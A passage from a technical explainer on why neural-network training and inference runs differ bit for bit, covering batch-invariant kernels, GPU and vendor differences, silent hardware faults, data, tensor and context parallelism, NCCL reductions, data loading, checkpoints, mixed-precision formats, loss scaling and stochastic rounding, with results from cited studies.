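The Thinking Machines analysis concerns inference, the use of a finished model. A server processes requests in larger batches when traffic is heavy, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. The lab generated 1,000 answers to the same prompt with Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, always taking the most probable next token. It got 80 different answers, which matched for the first 102 tokens. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

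In ordinary training, the configuration normally fixes the batch shapes, so two identical runs call each kernel with the same shapes in the same order, and their results can match even if no kernel is batch invariant. If an engineer changes how many sequences a GPU processes at once, or the length to which the program pads them, the same examples may give slightly different predictions because shape can affect the order of additions. Batch-invariant kernels would keep those predictions the same, but not the gradients of the weights, which are sums over the batch and have a different number of terms when the batch size changes.

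Reinforcement learning trains a language model on text the model has generated itself. An inference program generates the text, and a separate training program updates the weights. If batch sizes vary during generation, two runs with the same seed may train on different text. The two programs also tend to use different kernels, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems this way. Without a correction for the mismatch, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly with the correction, and also without it once both programs gave bitwise identical probabilities.

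### Replacing the GPU

Moving a job to another type of GPU can change both the kernels and the arithmetic inside them. Cooper and colleagues used cuBLAS to run FP32 matrix multiplications of seven shapes on an A100, an L40S and an H100, three NVIDIA cards with different architectures. The A100 and the L40S gave different bits for all seven shapes, the H100 and the L40S for five, and the A100 and the H100 for four. When two cards' results differed, 88% to 99% of the output elements were different, by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. The researchers attribute the matches to cuBLAS happening to choose the same kernel for both cards.

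One cause is the number of SMs, because a common rule for split-K sets the number of parts so that all SMs have work. For one shape, this rule gave 2 parts on the A100 (108 SMs), 8 on the L40S (142 SMs) and 16 on the H100 (114 SMs).

Another cause is the tensor cores, whose internal rounding NVIDIA does not document. Yang and colleagues model one instruction as adding a fixed number of products to the running total and rounding once, so a chip that handles more products per instruction would round less often. Cooper's team ran the same TF32 kernel on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The A100 and L40S, which use the same tensor core instruction, gave the same results on all nine shapes tested. The H100, which uses a different instruction, gave different results from both on all nine. When the team used ordinary FP32 instructions in a fixed order, all three cards gave the same results on every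 shape. The differences therefore came from the order of additions and the tensor cores, not from the basic FP32 arithmetic.

Switching to another hardware vendor usually changes the software libraries too. Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base in MXFP4 for 200 steps on an AMD MI350X and an NVIDIA GB200, from identical weights on the same data. With each vendor's own matrix library, the losses differed from the first step. The median difference was 0.75% on educational web text and 1.19% on source code, and the largest differences were 13% and 20%, respectively. The two setups also used different attention kernels, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from the chips. The later differences also include any growth of earlier ones during training.

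Two smaller hardware and compiler differences can change a result even when the order of operations is the same. The first is the fused multiply-add, the single instruction that rounds $a \times b + c$ once instead of twice. Take $a = b = 1 + 2^{-13}$ and $c = -(1 + 2^{-12})$ in FP32. The exact product is $1 + 2^{-12} + 2^{-26}$, and the last term is too small for FP32 to keep. The two methods give

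$$\mathrm{fl}(\mathrm{fl}(ab) + c) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{fl}(ab + c) = 2^{-26}$$

In most cases the results differ only in the last bit, if at all.

The second difference concerns *subnormal numbers*, which are closer to zero than the smallest number a format can store at full precision. In FP32 this limit is about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. Calculations with subnormals can be slow, so some processors replace them with zero. Donaghy and colleagues report that Apple GPUs do this, while CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs keep subnormals by default. Subnormals can occur during training in AdamW's running average of squared gradients, because a gradient of $10^{-20}$ has a square of $10^{-40}$. Replacing such a value with zero would barely affect the next update, since AdamW adds a much larger constant to the square root of the average before dividing by it, but the optimizer states would no longer be bitwise identical.

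### Silent hardware faults

Every difference described so far can arise on hardware that works as designed, but faulty hardware can also return a wrong result without reporting an error. This is called *silent data corruption*, and the error can be much larger than a rounding difference. For example, flipping a single exponent bit in a BF16 number multiplies or divides it by 2, 4, 16, 256 or more, depending on the bit (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *TrainSDC*).

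Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 nodes (servers with several processors for machine learning) that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on each faulty node and on a healthy one, using a compiler that fixed the order of all instructions. All healthy nodes gave identical results, so any mismatch had to come from a fault.

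Three of the 15 nodes made no errors in the first experiment, while on the worst node about 3% of the values computed in the forward pass of attention were wrong. The errors often came in bursts, and some wrong values were off by more than 100 times the correct value. Their effect on the gradient as a whole was small. The error vector was at most 5.1% as long as the true gradient at any step on any node, and on eight of the nodes it never exceeded 0.8%.

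The team then let the errors accumulate while pretraining a model from scratch. The weights drifted away from those on the healthy node, but the loss curves looked the same. One node made no errors until about step 450, and then its weights drifted quickly. Most nodes drifted at similar rates even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault mainly triggers the divergence, and that the shape of the loss as a function of the weights determines how fast it grows.

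Most models fine-tuned (trained further for a specific task) on faulty nodes were about as accurate as those from the healthy node. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more often than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order. On one node, though, the loss spiked near the end of a task, and the resulting model got every test question wrong. Each of these models was trained entirely on one faulty node, which makes the effects easier to see than in a large cluster where most nodes are healthy.

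In large training runs, such faults happen regularly. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a paper on permanent GPU faults, cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figure leaves out any faults that didn't interrupt the run. According to the paper, heavy training loads can activate defects that factory tests would probably miss.

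Other researchers inject artificial faults, which lets them control where and when the errors occur. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that some faults look like harmless numerical noise, while others cause loss spikes or lasting changes in the weights. Xia and colleagues measured how much fault-free runs of two small language models differed, and used this as a baseline for the effects of injected faults. The losses of the fault-free runs differed by up to 0.009 at any one step and by less than 0.0005 at the end of training. In the forward pass, errors in attention's queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but led to the largest differences at the end of training.

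Run-to-run determinism makes hardware faults easier to identify. An engineer can repeat a suspicious step on another card of the same type with the same software and inputs, and a mismatch in even one bit points to a fault. Ma and colleagues tried using checksums on the matrix multiplications, but found that these did not detect faults reliably, and suggest that recomputation may be the best method. If the step uses atomic additions, two healthy cards can also produce different results, so the engineer has to judge whether the difference is larger than usual.

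## How splitting the work across GPUs changes sums, random draws and data order

Even on healthy hardware with fixed software, a training run usually gives different results when it moves to a different number of GPUs. Most ways of dividing the work among GPUs also divide sums, so changing the number of GPUs regroups the additions and can change how they round. The move can also cause differences unrelated to rounding, such as dropout switching off different units or the same examples ending up in different batches.

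### Splitting the batch

In *data parallelism*, every GPU has a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Each GPU sums every weight's gradient over its own tokens. The GPUs then add these partial sums, and every copy of the model makes the same update.

Suppose a batch has eight examples, which contribute 100, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −100, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 to the slope of one weight. The exact sum is 1.5. Each GPU adds its own examples from left to right in BF16, and the GPUs then combine their partial sums from left to right. BF16 numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so 100 + 0.25 falls halfway between 100 and 100.5 and rounds back to 100.

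| GPUs | Partial sums | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 100, −100 | 0 |
| 4 | 100, 0.5, −100, 0.5 | 1 |

On a single GPU, rounding removes the first three small contributions when they are added to 100, but not the last three, because the −100 has already brought the total back to zero. With two GPUs, rounding removes all six. With four, two of the GPUs have only small contributions to add, and their partial sums of 0.5 are large enough not to be rounded away. In FP32 all three totals would be exactly 1.5, because these numbers need few bits. Real gradients tend to fill the whole significand, so most FP32 additions round too, but the errors are much smaller.

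Adding data-parallel GPUs also leaves fewer examples on each one, so *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats a change in their number as a change of batch size. Batch-invariant kernels would preserve the predictions through any such change, but not the weight gradients.

A GPU without enough memory for its whole share can process it in several *micro-batches* and add up their gradients before updating the weights. This also splits the sum. In the example, one GPU that processes two micro-batches of four examples gets partial sums of 100 and −100, which total 0, as two GPUs do. An engineer can therefore change the parallelism layout without adding or removing a GPU.

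Averaging the loss can also make the result depend on how the work is split. If each GPU divides its summed loss by its own number of tokens and the GPUs then average the results, a token counts for more on a GPU that has fewer of them. The result then depends on how the examples are distributed, even in exact arithmetic. Dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch avoids this. But Rhyner and colleagues point out that dividing the partial sums before the GPUs combine them still adds a rounding step that depends on the split, unless the divisor is a power of two.

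### Splitting the model or the text

*Tensor parallelism* divides individual matrix multiplications among GPUs. Suppose $C$ GPUs multiply an input matrix $X$ by a weight matrix $W$. In a *column-parallel* layer, each GPU has a block of the columns of $W$. In a *row-parallel* layer, each has a block of the rows, together with the matching columns of $X$:

$$\text{column-parallel: } XW = [\,XW_1 \;\; XW_2 \;\cdots\; XW_C\,], \qquad \text{row-parallel: } XW = \sum_{i=1}^{C} X_i W_i$$

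A column-parallel layer computes each output entirely on one GPU. In a row-parallel layer, every GPU computes a partial sum for every output, and the GPUs then have to add these partial sums. If each output is a sum of 4,096 products, two GPUs form two partial sums of 2,048 products each, while four GPUs form four of 1,024. Zhang and colleagues explain that language models alternate between the two kinds of layer because each GPU's outputs from a column-parallel layer are the inputs it needs for the next row-parallel layer.

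They conclude that only the row-parallel layers depend on the number of GPUs. This is right for inference, as long as the library picks a kernel with the same reduction order for the narrower matrices. In the backward pass, the column-parallel layers depend on the number of GPUs instead. Every GPU in a column-parallel layer used the whole input, so by the chain rule the gradient of that input is a sum over GPUs, $dX = \sum_i dO_i W_i^\top$, where $dO_i$ is the gradient of the output on GPU $i$. Training therefore involves a sum in both kinds of layer whose grouping depends on the number of GPUs.

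Splitting a model across a different number of GPUs can change its answers. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same prompts from AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, using tensor parallelism over 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs. The outputs differed in all four settings, and accuracy varied by more than 4%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a 4% difference is little more than one problem.

Using more GPUs does not change the result if no sum is split across them. Rhyner and colleagues compared AMD and NVIDIA hardware on one GPU and again on four, dividing only the output rows and the attention heads among the four. With each vendor's ordinary libraries, the losses on four GPUs matched those on one, although the losses differed between vendors.

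*Context parallelism* divides long texts, so that each GPU has a stretch of the tokens. Attention then needs keys and values from other GPUs. The output for token $i$ is

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}-m_i}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}-m_i}}$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the score of query $i$ with key $j$, and $m_i$ is the largest score for that query, which the kernel subtracts to prevent overflow. Both sums run over the keys, so context parallelism splits both. The kernel doesn't know the largest score until it has seen every key. Whenever it finds a larger one, it multiplies the sums so far by $e^{m_{\mathrm{old}}-m_{\mathrm{new}}}$, and this multiplication rounds too. Moving the boundaries between stretches therefore changes the grouping of the additions and can also change the rescaling. In the backward pass, the gradients of the queries, keys and values are also sums over tokens on several GPUs,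 and so are the gradients of the weights.

*Pipeline parallelism* splits the layers into stages on different GPUs, and each stage passes its output to the next. The sums within each layer stay whole, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that changing the number of stages does not affect the output of inference. Training, however, has at least one sum across all layers. Many training recipes *clip* the gradient. They calculate its overall length from the squares of all the slopes and shrink every slope by the same factor if the length exceeds a limit. Rhyner and colleagues list this calculation among the sums that a layout-invariant system has to control. If each stage adds up the squares for its own layers, changing the number of stages regroups the sum. On steps where clipping takes effect, a change in the last bit of the length can then reach every weight in the model.

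### How GPUs combine their partial sums

In a *collective* operation, a group of GPUs exchange data and, in some cases, add it up. Data parallelism needs *all-reduce*, which adds matching numbers from every GPU and gives all of them the totals. On NVIDIA hardware, training software usually uses a library called NCCL for this. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the library's two main methods, the ring and the tree.

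In a ring of $k$ GPUs, each GPU sends data only to the next one:

1. Every GPU cuts its array of numbers into $k$ segments and sends a different segment to its neighbour.
2. The neighbour adds its own values for that segment and passes the partial sum on.
3. After $k-1$ transfers, each segment has collected a contribution from every GPU, and its total is on one of them.
4. The totals travel around the ring for another $k-1$ transfers, so that every GPU gets all of them.

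Each segment starts at a different GPU, so its additions happen in a different order. Suppose GPUs 0 to 3 have partial sums of 100, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 for each of four weights, and the four weights fall into different segments. In BF16 the ring gives:

| Segment starts at | Order of additions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| GPU 0 | ((100 + 0.25) + 0.25) + 0.25 | 100 |
| GPU 1 | ((0.25 + 0.25) + 0.25) + 100 | 101 |
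| GPU 2 | ((0.25 + 0.25) + 100) + 0.25 | 101 |
| GPU 3 | ((0.25 + 100) + 0.25) + 0.25 | 100 |

The contributions are the same for all four weights, but the total depends on where in the array a weight's gradient happens to be.

In a tree, the outermost GPUs send their numbers to a parent, which adds its own and passes the result up. The GPU at the root completes the total and sends it back down. Grouping the same four numbers as (100 + 0.25) + (0.25 + 0.25) gives 100.5, which no ring order produced. The tree branches only between servers. Within a server, NCCL links the GPUs in a chain. *Snoopie* (2026), a paper on a tool for visualizing GPU communication, shows this for a server with eight GPUs. Some network switches can also do additions, so the grouping then depends on the network hardware. With only two GPUs, each total needs a single addition, so these methods should all give the same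 result.

By default, NCCL selects a method for each operation based on message size, GPU type and *topology* (how the GPUs are connected). In Hu and colleagues' benchmarks, rings were faster for large messages and trees for small ones. NCCL also sets the number of *channels*. Each channel runs on its own SM and handles its own part of the array, so changing the number of channels moves the boundaries between segments.

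These decisions come from a built-in performance model. Unlike the choices of an autotuner that times the candidates afresh, they should be the same whenever the same job runs on the same machines. But they may change if a cluster's scheduling software places the second run on servers with different connections, or if the version of NCCL changes. Donaghy and colleagues note that the same factors determine the order in *reduce-scatter*, a collective that leaves each GPU with the totals for only one segment. Training software uses it when each GPU stores only part of the weights.

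*Gradient buckets* also affect the position of a weight's gradient in the array. Sending each gradient separately would be slow, so PyTorch's standard data-parallel software groups gradients into buckets and runs an all-reduce on each bucket. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found in *EasyScale* that this grouping can make a resumed run differ from an uninterrupted one. The software first fills the buckets in the reverse order of the network's operations, then regroups the gradients after the first batch in the order they became ready. A run that restarts from a checkpoint goes back to the initial buckets for one batch, while an uninterrupted run keeps the regrouped ones. Some gradients are then in different segments of the ring, so their sums can round differently in that step, which is enough to make the runs diverge.

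### Repeating a layout and changing it

With a ring or a tree, a GPU waits for data from particular neighbours before it adds, so a slow connection delays the result without changing the order of addition. Zhang and colleagues list all-reduce among the operations that are often nondeterministic, but in the methods Hu's team describe, only the choice of method and the way the array is divided can vary. A job with a fixed layout can therefore repeat exactly if its kernels and random draws also repeat.

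Asynchronous training does not repeat even with a fixed layout. GPUs apply their gradients without waiting for one another, so the order of updates depends on which GPU finishes first. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason large training jobs vary from run to run.

The exact repeat that Rhyner and colleagues observed with Qwen3-8B-Base on two GPUs fits this account, but it is a weak test of the collectives, which had only two partial sums to add. When they used four GPUs, again with tensor parallelism, some of the model's predictions changed before any training. The size of the effect depends heavily on the number format, since 18 times as many predicted tokens changed in MXFP4 as in BF16.

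They also had a finished version of the model answer 32 general-knowledge questions, always choosing the most probable next token. In each format they compared the first 64 tokens of every answer with those from one GPU that processed one question at a time:

| Setup | Identical answers, BF16 in deterministic mode | Identical answers, MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions at a time, one GPU | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
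| Four questions at a time, four GPUs | 25 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

Deterministic mode did not prevent these changes because each setup was repeatable by itself.

*Elastic training* changes the number of GPUs during a run, for example to use machines that are temporarily idle. Rhyner and colleagues tested it by training Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD GPUs, with a batch of four sequences of 4,096 tokens, and changing the layout every 40 steps. The run started on one GPU, then used four with data parallelism, two with context parallelism, four with tensor parallelism and two with data parallelism. The researchers' method, which sums without intermediate rounding, kept every loss identical to that of an uninterrupted run on one GPU. With ordinary MXFP4 arithmetic, the losses first differed at step 41, after the first change of layout, and never matched again. The difference reached 4.2% on educational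 web text and 3.0% on source code.

Saving and reloading the model did not cause this. Control runs that stopped and resumed at the same steps but stayed on one GPU reproduced the uninterrupted losses bit for bit. The experiment doesn't show how much each later layout change contributed, because the runs already had different weights by then. MXFP4 was far more sensitive than BF16 in the earlier comparison, so these percentages are a poor guide to training in BF16.

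### Batch sizes and random draws

Adding GPUs can change the trained model even without rounding error, because engineers often enlarge the batch to keep all the GPUs busy and then have to adjust the learning rate. Mattson and colleagues report that ResNet-50, an image classifier, needed about 64 passes through its data to reach the target accuracy with batches of about 4,000 images, but could need more than 80 with batches of about 16,000.

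Some elastic training software makes such adjustments automatically. Li and colleagues used two such systems to train a smaller classifier on different numbers of GPUs, keeping the seed fixed. After 100 passes through the data, overall accuracy varied by 0.6% with the first system and 2.8% with the second. Accuracy on individual image classes varied by up to 7.4% with the first and 17.3% with the second. The comparison does not separate the effect of the adjustments from that of rounding or different random draws.

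Batch normalization, a common layer in image models, rescales its inputs using the mean and variance of the batch. By default, each GPU usually computes these statistics from only its own examples, so changing the number of GPUs can also change the calculation. If 32 images are split across four GPUs instead of two, each GPU computes the statistics from 8 images instead of 16.

Random draws depend on how the work is split across GPUs because an ordinary random number generator updates its internal state with each draw. In data-parallel training, each GPU typically has its own generator with its own starting state. If an example moves from GPU 0 to GPU 2, its dropout mask, the record of which units are off, comes from a different sequence. Donaghy and colleagues add that even within one NVIDIA GPU, the generator spreads its work over thousands of parallel lanes, and how a kernel divides the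 work determines which lane draws which number. Changing an array's size can therefore change its random values.

Using a different dropout mask changes a run far more than a last-bit difference does. At a dropout rate of 10%, two independent masks differ on about 18% of the units, so the runs clearly diverge in the first step.

The remedy in Open-1B is a *counter-based generator*, which has no running state. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position:

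$$x_i = f(\text{seed},\, i)$$

Any GPU can calculate the millionth random number without first calculating the 999,999 before it, and every GPU gets the same value. The position $i$ has to be counted across the whole job. If the program counted from the start of each GPU's share, the numbers would again depend on how the work was split.

Li and colleagues keep ordinary random number generators but fix the number of logical workers. A job designed for four workers always has four, each with its own generator state. If only two GPUs are available, each runs two workers in turn and restores a worker's state before resuming it.

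### Data order and packing

The *data loader*, the software that reads the training data, often gives each GPU its own portion of the dataset. Suppose the dataset contains examples 0 to 7 and each batch has four. With two GPUs, each takes two examples at a time from its half, while with four GPUs, each takes one at a time from its quarter.

| GPUs | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
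| 4 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |

Both runs use every example once, but their first updates come from different examples. Data loaders also run several background processes, which prepare batches in advance and may crop or rotate images at random. If each process has its own random number generator, changing the number of processes also changes how the images are cropped or rotated.

Documents used to train language models vary in length, so the loader usually joins them end to end and cuts the result into windows of equal length, a step called *packing*. If each GPU packs its own documents, changing the number of GPUs moves the cuts. A document that was whole in one run may then be split in another, or share a window with different text.

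Donaghy and colleagues avoid these problems by defining a single stream of data before dividing it. One random generator chooses which source, such as web pages or code, supplies the next document. Two more set the order of files within a source and documents within a file. The loader joins the documents, with a separator after each, and cuts the stream into windows $W_0, W_1, W_2, \ldots$ of 4,097 tokens. Each step takes the next range of windows. With $R$ data-parallel GPUs, window $W_m$ goes to GPU $m \bmod R$. Changing $R$ moves windows between GPUs, but each step still trains on the same text.

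The generators need a number for each source, which the loader derives from the source's name. Python's built-in hash function gives different results for the same name in different processes, which could change the data order even with a fixed seed, so the developers use the standard hash function SHA-256 instead.

In this scheme, the micro-batches have to divide evenly among the GPUs, or some GPUs would be idle. Open-1B used 288 micro-batches per step in its main phase, which gives each of 48 GPUs six but would not divide evenly among 40. The stream fixes which windows contribute to a gradient, but changing the number of GPUs still regroups their sum, so fixing the data order alone does not make results the same across GPU layouts.

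### Resuming from a checkpoint

To continue a run exactly, a checkpoint must contain more than the weights and the optimizer state. The learning-rate schedule has to resume at the right step, and ordinary random generators need their saved states. The data loader has to continue from the same place. For Open-1B's stream, this means saving the number of documents taken from each source, the number of passes through each source, the state of the generator that mixes the sources, and the partly filled window at the end of the stream. None of these depends on the number of GPUs, so a job can resume on a larger or smaller cluster with the same data.

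Saving the loader's position is harder when background processes prepare batches in advance, because at a checkpoint they may already have drawn random numbers for batches the model has not yet seen. If the program saves the random number generators' current states, the resumed run skips those draws and prepares the next batches differently. Li and colleagues therefore keep a queue of earlier generator states, one for each waiting batch, and save the states that match the model's progress.

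To reproduce a run after a restart, a checkpoint also needs to record which gradients belong to which bucket. Li and colleagues trained several models on four GPUs and then restarted them on two. Without this record, the losses after the restart no longer matched those of an uninterrupted run. Their software now saves the bucket assignment, restores it before the first batch, and prevents PyTorch from regrouping the gradients afterwards.

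## Mixed and low precision

Even in FP32, two runs can diverge if their kernels add numbers in a different order. The number format determines how large a difference the changed order produces, but it does not by itself make a run nondeterministic, so even a 4-bit run repeats exactly if its kernels add in the same order each time.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*) ran a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in BF16 on single texts and then on batches. For texts of 256 tokens, batching changed the gap between the two highest-scoring next tokens in slightly more than half of all predictions. For texts of 512 tokens, it changed none at any of the three batch sizes they tried. All runs used BF16, so the difference between the two lengths must have come from the kernels, which presumably kept the same reduction order with and without batching at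 512 tokens.

### Number formats and their roundoff

A format with $p$ significand bits has a unit roundoff of $2^{-p}$, so removing one bit doubles it. The table gives the significand sizes and ranges listed in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), along with the unit roundoffs that follow from the significand sizes.

| Format | Total bits | Significand bits $p$ | Unit roundoff | Largest value |
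|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 24 | 0.000006% | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| TF32 | 19 | 11 | 0.05% | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 11 | 0.05% | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 0.4% | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 6.25% | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 3 | 12.5% | 57,344 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 25% | 6 |

The labels in brackets give the numbers of exponent bits and stored significand bits. The count $p$ is one higher than the number of stored significand bits because it includes the leading 1, which the formats don't store. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. MXFP4 makes these few values usable by dividing an array into blocks of 32 numbers and giving each block a shared power-of-two scale. Each number is represented by an FP4 value times its block's scale. Numbers much smaller than the largest in their block have relative errors above 25%, and many become zero.

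Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also compared three formats on 32,640 predictions, each made once alone and once in a batch of 32. The gap between the top two scores typically shifted by 0.084 in BF16, 0.011 in FP16 and 0.000012 in FP32. The most probable token changed 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32. BF16 has three fewer significand bits than FP16, so its shifts should be 8 times as large, and the measured ratio was 7.9.

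The same rule predicts that FP16 shifts would be 8,192 times as large as FP32 shifts, but they were only about 870 times as large. This is probably because 16-bit matrix multiplications usually add in FP32 and round once at the end, so changing the order of the additions moves the result by at most one or two steps of the 16-bit format. When the result is also in FP32, errors from the additions can span many steps. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the internal values of larger models. When only the batch size changed, a typical value in Qwen3-8B moved by three steps of its own format in both FP16 and BF16. In FP32, a typical value in another model moved by 33 steps, while two models on a different GPU showed no change. These experiments cover inference, where a difference cannot affect later weights.

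### A mixed-precision training step

*Mixed-precision training* uses a narrow format for most multiplications and FP32 where small errors would do the most damage. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, described the method for FP16. With BF16, one step works as follows:

1. The program keeps a *master copy* of the weights in FP32 and rounds it to BF16 for use in this step.
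2. The GPU multiplies BF16 weights by BF16 inputs. The product of two 8-bit significands has at most 16 bits, so it fits into FP32 without rounding.
3. The GPU adds the products in FP32. A changed reduction order creates a difference here, usually in the last few bits.
4. The GPU rounds each finished sum to BF16, and the next layer uses the result as its input.
5. The backward pass computes the gradients with the same kind of multiplication, addition and rounding.
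6. The optimizer calculates the update in FP32 and adds it to the master copy.

The conversions to BF16 in steps 1 and 4 remove most last-bit differences but greatly enlarge a few. There are 65,536 FP32 numbers for every BF16 number, so sums from two runs that differ by one FP32 step usually round to the same BF16 number. About once in 65,536 times, a rounding boundary lies between them, and the results are a whole BF16 step apart.

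In general, let $d$ be the difference between two values and $\Delta$ the larger spacing of the narrow format. If the values are equally likely to fall anywhere between two boundaries, then

$$P(\text{different results}) = \frac{d}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{average difference} = \frac{d}{\Delta}\cdot\Delta = d$$

Rounding therefore leaves the average difference unchanged but concentrates it in a few values. This disrupts the next layer more, because that layer adds up thousands of inputs, and differences with random signs cancel less well when they are few and large than when they are many and small. The root mean square difference, which measures the typical effect on such a sum, rises from $d$ to $\sqrt{d\Delta}$. For an initial difference of one FP32 step, conversion to BF16 multiplies the root mean square by 256.

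The addition in step 6 also rounds away some differences. Suppose a weight is 1 and its update is 0.0001. A last-bit FP32 difference in the update is usually too small to change the sum. But if the update differs by about one BF16 step (0.4% to 0.8%), the new weight differs by three to seven FP32 steps, and the master copy carries this difference into the next training step.

Without a master copy, a BF16 weight of 1 would lose an update of 0.0001 entirely, because BF16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart and 1.0001 rounds back to 1. Narang and colleagues found that when they updated FP16 weights directly, a speech recognition model lost 80% of its accuracy relative to FP32 training.

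The additions in step 3 may also be less precise than FP32. Khattak and Mikaitis fed specially chosen numbers to NVIDIA's tensor cores to work out how they add. The circuits align a group of products with the largest one, cut off bits beyond a fixed width, and add the group all at once. FP32 has 23 bits after the binary point, but the H100's native FP8 circuits keep only 13. Adding $2^{-14}$ to 1 twice therefore gives 1, while adding the two small numbers together first gives $1 + 2^{-13}$. Changing the order of addition can thus cause differences about a thousand times as large as with true FP32 addition. The newer B200 keeps 25 bits. The H100 also has an instruction that converts FP8 inputs to FP16 and uses the more precise FP16 circuits, so the choice of kernel can affect precision as well as order.

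### Scales and thresholds that turn small differences into large ones

Conversion to FP4 has much wider gaps between results. For example, 2.49 becomes 2 and 2.51 becomes 3. In MXFP4, a small difference can also change the scale of a block and so affect up to 32 values at once. Suppose the program takes the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest value, then divides it by 4 to get the scale. In BF16, 7.97 and 8 are neighbouring numbers, but they give scales of 1 and 2:

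| Original value | Stored value if the largest is 7.97 | Stored value if the largest is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

A scale can also change without any earlier rounding difference. If each GPU forms blocks from its own part of an array, changing the number of GPUs can put a value into a block with different neighbours and a different scale. Rhyner and colleagues prevent this by assigning each value to a block by its position in the full array.

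FP16 training can produce an even larger jump, because a tiny difference may decide whether a run updates its weights at all. Many gradients are too small for FP16 to represent accurately, and the smallest become zero. The usual remedy is *loss scaling*, which multiplies the loss by a factor $S > 1$. By the chain rule, this multiplies every gradient by $S$, so the program divides the gradients by $S$ before the update. Narang and colleagues trained an object detection model that failed in FP16 without scaling but matched its FP32 accuracy with $S = 8$.

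If the loss scale $S$ is too large, some gradients exceed FP16's range and become infinite. *Dynamic loss scaling* adjusts $S$ during training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the program checks the gradients for infinite or invalid values before each update. If it finds any, it skips the update and reduces $S$. After a set number of steps without overflow, it raises $S$ again.

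The largest FP16 number is 65,504, and anything from 65,520 upwards rounds to infinity. If the largest scaled gradient, before conversion from FP32, is 65,519.996 in one run and 65,520 in the other, the first run updates its weights and the second skips the update. The two values are neighbouring FP32 numbers, but the runs now differ by a full training step. A last-bit difference is unlikely to decide any particular overflow check, but the program keeps raising $S$ until something overflows, so training repeatedly comes close to the threshold. BF16 usually needs no loss scaling because its range is far wider than FP16's.

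### Stochastic rounding

*Stochastic rounding* chooses at random between the two nearest representable numbers, with the closer one more likely. If $\lfloor x \rfloor$ and $\lceil x \rceil$ are the representable numbers just below and above $x$, and $\Delta$ is the distance between them, then

$$\mathrm{SR}(x) = \begin{cases} \lceil x \rceil & \text{with probability } (x - \lfloor x \rfloor)/\Delta \\ \lfloor x \rfloor & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

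Stochastic rounding rounds a number $x$ up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average result is exactly $x$. If a BF16 weight of 1 receives an update of 0.001, ordinary rounding always returns 1. Stochastic rounding returns about 1.008 roughly one time in eight, so repeated small updates have the right effect on average. This allows training without an FP32 master copy of the weights. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (Ozkara, Yu and Park, 2025) describes training language models with up to 6.7 billion parameters this way. It reports better predictions than with mixed precision, up to 1.54 times the speed and 30% less memory, though the method needed a higher learning rate to work well.

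To round a number stochastically, the computer adds a random number to the bits it is about to discard, then cuts them off. Each weight needs a new random number at every step. If two runs use the same random numbers, stochastic rounding can be exactly repeatable, and two values that differ by a small amount $d$ round to different results with probability $d/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between neighbouring representable numbers, just as in ordinary rounding. If the random numbers differ, even identical values can round to different results. For a value a fraction $f$ of the way between its neighbours, the probability is $2f(1-f)$, which averages one third over all positions. The runs would then differ in about a third of their weights after one update.

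In data-parallel training, the GPUs must round their copies of each weight the same way, or the copies drift apart within a single run. Ozkara and colleagues therefore switch every GPU to a shared random state for the weight update and restore its own state afterwards. This isn't always enough if each GPU stores only part of the weights, because a weight's random number may then depend on its position within that GPU's share. The counter-based generator that Donaghy and colleagues use for Open-1B would solve this if the program numbered the weights across the whole model. The generator would also need the step number as an input, or each weight would get the same random number at every step. Some chips, such as Amazon's Trainium, can round stochastically whenever they convert to a narrower format. Repeating a run exactly then requires controlling all of those random numbers.

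### Why exact sums do not make a 4-bit model stable

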